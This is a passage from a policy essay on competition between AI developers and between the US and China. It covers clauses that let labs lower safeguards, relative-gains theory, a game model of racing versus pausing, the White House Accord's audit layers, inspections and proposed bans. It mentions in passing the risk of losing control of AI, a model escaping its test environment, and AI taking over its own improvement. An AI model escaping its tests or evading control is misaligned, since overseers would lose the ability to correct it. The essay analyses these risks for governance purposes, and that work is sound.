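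Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

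Both companies justified the clauses by saying that their own safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. A company that didn't care about being ahead could make the same argument, since it would have little reason to pay for a safeguard that no longer protected anyone. The clauses therefore don't prove that companies put position before safety. Williams and colleagues note that no framework lists competitive disadvantage as a reason, though they think companies may have it in mind.

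The argument works best for a well-informed criminal, who can simply switch to the less protected model. It works badly for accidents. If a model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second model with the same fault harms additional users. The risk of losing control of a model can also add up. If five companies each accept a 1% chance of this, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is almost 5%, even though each company can say that it added only one percentage point.

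A company may also misjudge its rival. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure their own models' dangerous abilities and keep some safeguards secret. If a company wrongly concludes that a competitor has weak safeguards and lowers its own, others may then have a real reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's limits the size of each reduction, but one careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their standards.

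Competition can also lead to more safety. A developer with a reputation for safety may attract customers more easily, and it will be better prepared for later regulation. If buyers can tell which model is safer, developers also compete on safety, and one that cuts back on it falls behind.

Williams and colleagues name no company that had lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any such change, outsiders will at least learn when a competitor's behaviour has led OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

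## Which agreements the reward structure allows

If two rival companies agreed on minimum safeguards and kept to them, neither would need to lower its safeguards to keep up with the other. But one of them may reject a deal that helps both because it helps the other more. In the 1980s and 1990s, scholars of international relations debated such refusals in terms of relative and absolute gains.

### When a partner's larger gain matters

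Suppose two countries could share methods for making AI reliable, and the deal would be worth 3 to country A and 5 to country B. Many scholars thought the main obstacle to such deals was cheating, because no world government can enforce them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that they had overlooked another obstacle. A can't be sure that B won't one day become an enemy and use its larger gain against A. Grieco expressed a state's view of a deal as

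value = own gain − *k* × (partner's gain − own gain)

where *k* is how much the state minds a gap. For A the value is 3 − 2*k*, so if *k* is above 1.5, A refuses even if it knows that B will keep every promise. We would expect *k* to be high between enemies and low between allies. B could rescue the deal by handing over 1 of its 5, so that each gains 4, but that is hard to arrange when nobody can put a price on what they are sharing.

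Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that this fear can block deals between two states, but argued that it matters much less when there are more. Suppose the deal gives A 3 and B 5, and A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If B is the only rival, A ends up 2 behind. If there is a second rival that gets nothing, the rivals gain 2.5 on average and A ends up 0.5 ahead. With nine rivals, of which only B gains, A ends up about 2.4 ahead.

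Having more rivals makes it easier for AI labs to agree on sharing something and harder for them to agree on holding back. If two of five American labs share a method for testing models, both gain on the other three, but if they agree to slow down, both fall behind. Between countries, Snidal's argument gives little reason to expect agreement, since only the US and China are near the front and each compares itself mainly with the other.

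Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed the fear to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. Even a state that cares only about its own gains will mind a rival gaining more if the rival can use the difference to take something by force later. Suppose A and B each hold half of something worth 100 and would be equally likely to win a war over it. If a deal raises B's chance of winning to 60%, B can expect 60 from a war, minus the cost of fighting. It already holds 50, so it attacks only if fighting would cost it less than 10. If a war would cost B 30, A can safely let B gain more, but if it would cost only 2, A should refuse the deal.

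By this test, the US and China should be able to make most deals about AI in medicine or office work. Nuclear weapons still make conquest disastrous for the attacker, and a better way of processing tax returns has no direct military use. Extra growth could pay for more weapons, but a buildup takes years and the other country can see it coming.

Cyber security fails the test more often. A country that learns of an unrepaired flaw can use it immediately and at little risk, so no government would send a rival its list of flaws before fixing them. Nuclear powers could also become much more afraid of each other's gains if AI made it possible to find hidden launchers, because a first strike would then be less dangerous for the attacker.

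Grieco, Powell and Snidal later debated each other in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal had chosen assumptions that avoided the argument he was supposed to answer, and that Powell had left out other reasons to fear a gap. Dependence on foreign AI is one such reason, because a country whose hospitals and offices rely on foreign models could lose access to them in a trade dispute, without anyone using force.

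### Two states deciding whether to pause

Roussel and colleagues turn fears like these into a model. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

- **The capability gap** is how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*.
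- **The cost of losing control**, *C*, falls on both states, whoever built the system. At *C* = 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- **Uncertainty**, *σ* (sigma), plays the part of *s* in the logistic formula, so a small *σ* means that a slight lead is likely to decide the race.

Racing raises a state's capability by 0.15 compared with pausing. But if the state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built.

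Take two equal states with *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and its payoff becomes

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, pausing is better as long as the rival pauses too. For any *W*, the level of *C* at which two equal states switch to pausing is

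*C* = 0.5 × *W* × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) / 0.15 − 1

The formula gives 1.59 with *W* = 1 and 0.81 with *W* = 0.7, so the danger needed to make a pause worthwhile falls by about half if second place is worth 30% of first place. Doubling the uncertainty to *σ* = 0.2 has a similar effect, lowering the required danger to 0.76 at *W* = 1.

Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. For equal states with *σ* = 0.1, *C* has to exceed 8.9 when *W* = 1, and 5.9 when *W* = 0.7. These are the payoffs to one of two equal states when *W* = 1:

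| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this state races | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Only the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. At *C* = 10, which they call Safe Harmony, a state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. At *C* = 4, each state does best by matching its rival. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, because both states want to pause together but neither wants to pause alone.

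How much trust a state needs depends on *C*. It should pause if it sees at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause when *C* = 4, or at least a 79% chance when *C* = 2. Diplomacy and inspections are most useful in this situation because they can change a state's decision without changing what it wants.

Agreements are weakest in the fourth situation, Subversion, in which a laggard races while the leader pauses. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still has a 62% chance, so it is willing to pause alone once *C* exceeds 1.35. But racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%, so the laggard keeps racing until *C* exceeds 3.56. When *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard takes advantage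 by racing.

A larger second prize can keep the laggard from racing. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning (*W* = 0.7), the laggard stops racing once *C* exceeds about 2.2. A laggard that put *C* at 3 would then pause, although it would race for a winner-take-all prize.

The word "pause" is misleading, though, because a state that pauses in this model can still build superintelligence and win, only more slowly and with no risk. Nobody wins under a real moratorium, so the results apply to one only if both states value a world without superintelligence at least as much as an even chance of winning safely. A country that expects AI to cure its diseases or save it from decline may value such a world less.

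Governments' beliefs about *C* also matter. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and point to expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is good evidence that people are worried, but weaker evidence that a government would give up a lead. President Trump has since revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety that Roussel and colleagues cite.

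### Deals for different rewards

The kind of deal that rivals can keep depends on the reward they are after:

| Main reward | Suitable deal | Most likely way to fail | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Sharing defences and results | The shared knowledge also helps an attacker | Smallpox eradication |
| Continuing contest | Equal limits with inspections | Secret cheating, or a contest over something else | US–Russian limits on warheads |
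| First-to-cross race | Sharing the prize | An outsider finishes first, or the winner breaks its promise | The human genome |

**Sharing defences.** During the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign against smallpox, and the US supplied money and experts. The campaign had a threshold to reach, because the virus dies out once too few people can catch it. Every vaccinated village made both countries safer, and neither could use the result against the other. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

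AI companies already share some defences. Anthropic gave Google, a direct competitor, early access to Mythos Preview so that Google could repair its own software. The closest equivalent between governments is a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to establish one with China this September. If one country warns that a model has escaped its test environment, the other can look for the same fault. A warning that also explained how to make a model attack other computers would fail Powell's test, but the two countries can leave out such details when necessary and still report the incident.

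The New START treaty, which came into force in 2011, set equal limits for the US and Russia. Each could deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty may have been relatively easy to agree on because both sides had more warheads than they needed for deterrence. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

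Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. At *C* = 1 in the payoff table, a state that secretly races against a pausing rival gets 0.07 more than it would by pausing. If the rival finds out in time and races too, the cheating state gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 from pausing. Inspectors who catch cheating one time in four therefore make it worse than pausing on average. A state that considers losing control no worse than losing the race (*C* = 0) gains more by cheating, so inspectors would have to catch it nearly three times in four.

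The "in time" condition is hard to meet. If inspectors need three months to notice that a rival has resumed training, and the honest side needs two more to restart its own, the rival gets a five-month head start, which is longer than the lead of most AI companies.

Rivals may also start competing on something the treaty doesn't limit. In 1922 Britain and the US accepted equal limits on battleships, which were too large to hide, and the navies then competed to build cruisers. An equal limit on the computing power used for training could encourage labs to compete on algorithms. If better algorithms make computing 2.8 times as effective each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, negotiators would have to cut the limit by about 64% a year to keep it equally strict.

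Even parties that accept equal limits can still disagree about what "equal" means. If the leader is at 110 and the laggard at 100, freezing both keeps the leader ahead, while allowing both to reach 120 eliminates its lead. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates bargaining over a deal's terms from enforcing it. He argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer. Holding out is especially dangerous with AI because the systems improve during the negotiations.

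**Sharing the prize.** In 1998 the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome before a publicly funded international project. The leaders of both efforts announced their first drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in the same week in February 2001. Because they shared the credit, neither side had to announce early to stop the other from taking all of it. But they made the deal near the end of the race, after it had already sped up both projects, and the public project did not finish the sequence until 2003.

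Another option is to remove part of the prize. In 1967, two years before the first landing, the Outer Space Treaty barred any country from claiming the Moon as territory. The US and the Soviet Union kept racing for prestige, but neither had to fear that the other would own the Moon.

For AI companies, sharing the prize lowers *W*. A promise to share later is risky, because a winner powerful enough to dominate its rivals could also break its word. Companies could instead exchange shares now. If two equally valuable labs each owned 30% of the other, the loser's shareholders would still get 30% of the prize. Competition authorities might object, and an exchange of shares wouldn't reassure the US and China, since either government could seize the other's holdings.

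### The White House Accord

The US has one agreement that covers most of its leading developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI of every kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

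1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

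At first it had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and publish a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is looser, since the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House announcement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

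The companies will probably meet these deadlines even without a law, because hiring a team and an auditor is a small development cost for companies of this size and doesn't put any of them behind the others. For the same reason, the accord will probably do little to slow the labs down, as Gan also expects.

The accord will be tested most when an auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a release, because fixing it would delay the release and a rival might release first. Under the accord, companies should fix such faults, but Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore release a model during the audit.

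The signatories also can't easily check on one another, because auditors report to each company's own board and each company sets its own minimum standards. If OpenAI can't see whether Google has kept its word, the accord does little to build the trust that a stricter agreement would need. The six signatories also don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese lab.

As a neutral inspector, the US government could test every lab's models and compare them without showing one lab's secrets to another. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with developers to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for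 vetting new models. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to game the tests, but it also prevents outsiders, including the Chinese government, from knowing how strict the tests are.

### Slowing down alone

A lab that slows down by itself, as Anthropic has by delaying its next training run, is in the row of the payoff table where only the rival races. This is easiest for a lab that has a long lead or would still gain a lot from second place, and at least the second condition holds for Anthropic. If the labs were level and the winner took everything, slowing down alone would make sense only if the danger were extreme.

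Slowing down alone can still help if it changes what rivals expect. At *C* = 2 in Roussel and colleagues' model, a rival that was 70% sure of others' restraint would race, and one that was 80% sure would pause. A delay that puts a company at a disadvantage is more convincing than a statement. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research partly to show China that it is serious before the two negotiate. But the same delay will encourage a rival that wants to exploit it, like the laggard in Subversion, to do so.

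Rivals also need a way to verify each other's restraint. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Banking offers a precedent, as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. If the same organisation had people inside each leading lab, it could confirm that all the labs were keeping to a limit without passing on any lab's training methods.

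An agreement on the limit itself is harder. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. But American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, so the common limits Amodei wants would need government help. In November he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The first three resemble provisions already in the accord. The last two would turn Anthropic's one-sided restraint into a common rule, at least within the US.

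### A legal ban

Some people want to go much further. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, launched this autumn.

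A ban in one country would stop the race among that country's companies, because none could get ahead by breaking a promise the others kept. But the country would be pausing alone, and a country that was behind might well keep racing. Amodei rejects a halt largely because he expects such a country to keep going.

An American law could avoid this problem by taking effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. Neither country would then have to pause alone, so the choice would be between both pausing and both racing. In the model, both states, even the laggard, prefer a joint pause to a joint race at every value of *C*, because a joint pause removes the danger and leaves the odds of winning unchanged. Each would still be tempted to pass the law and race in secret, so a conditional ban needs inspections as much as an unconditional one does.

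A ban on all large training runs might be easier to verify than a limit that allows some, because inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether a particular run was safe. They would still have to tell training apart from ordinary use, since the same chips do both, and they might see secrets that have nothing to do with the ban. Chip controls give the US a way to pressure China, but they also push China to make its own chips, which foreigners would find harder to count.

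The United States and China are a long way from letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a United Nations session at which Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI, while the two countries moved further apart. They could begin with a less intrusive step, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centres and the number of chips in each. New START's inspectors also started from figures that the United States and Russia had supplied about their own weapons.
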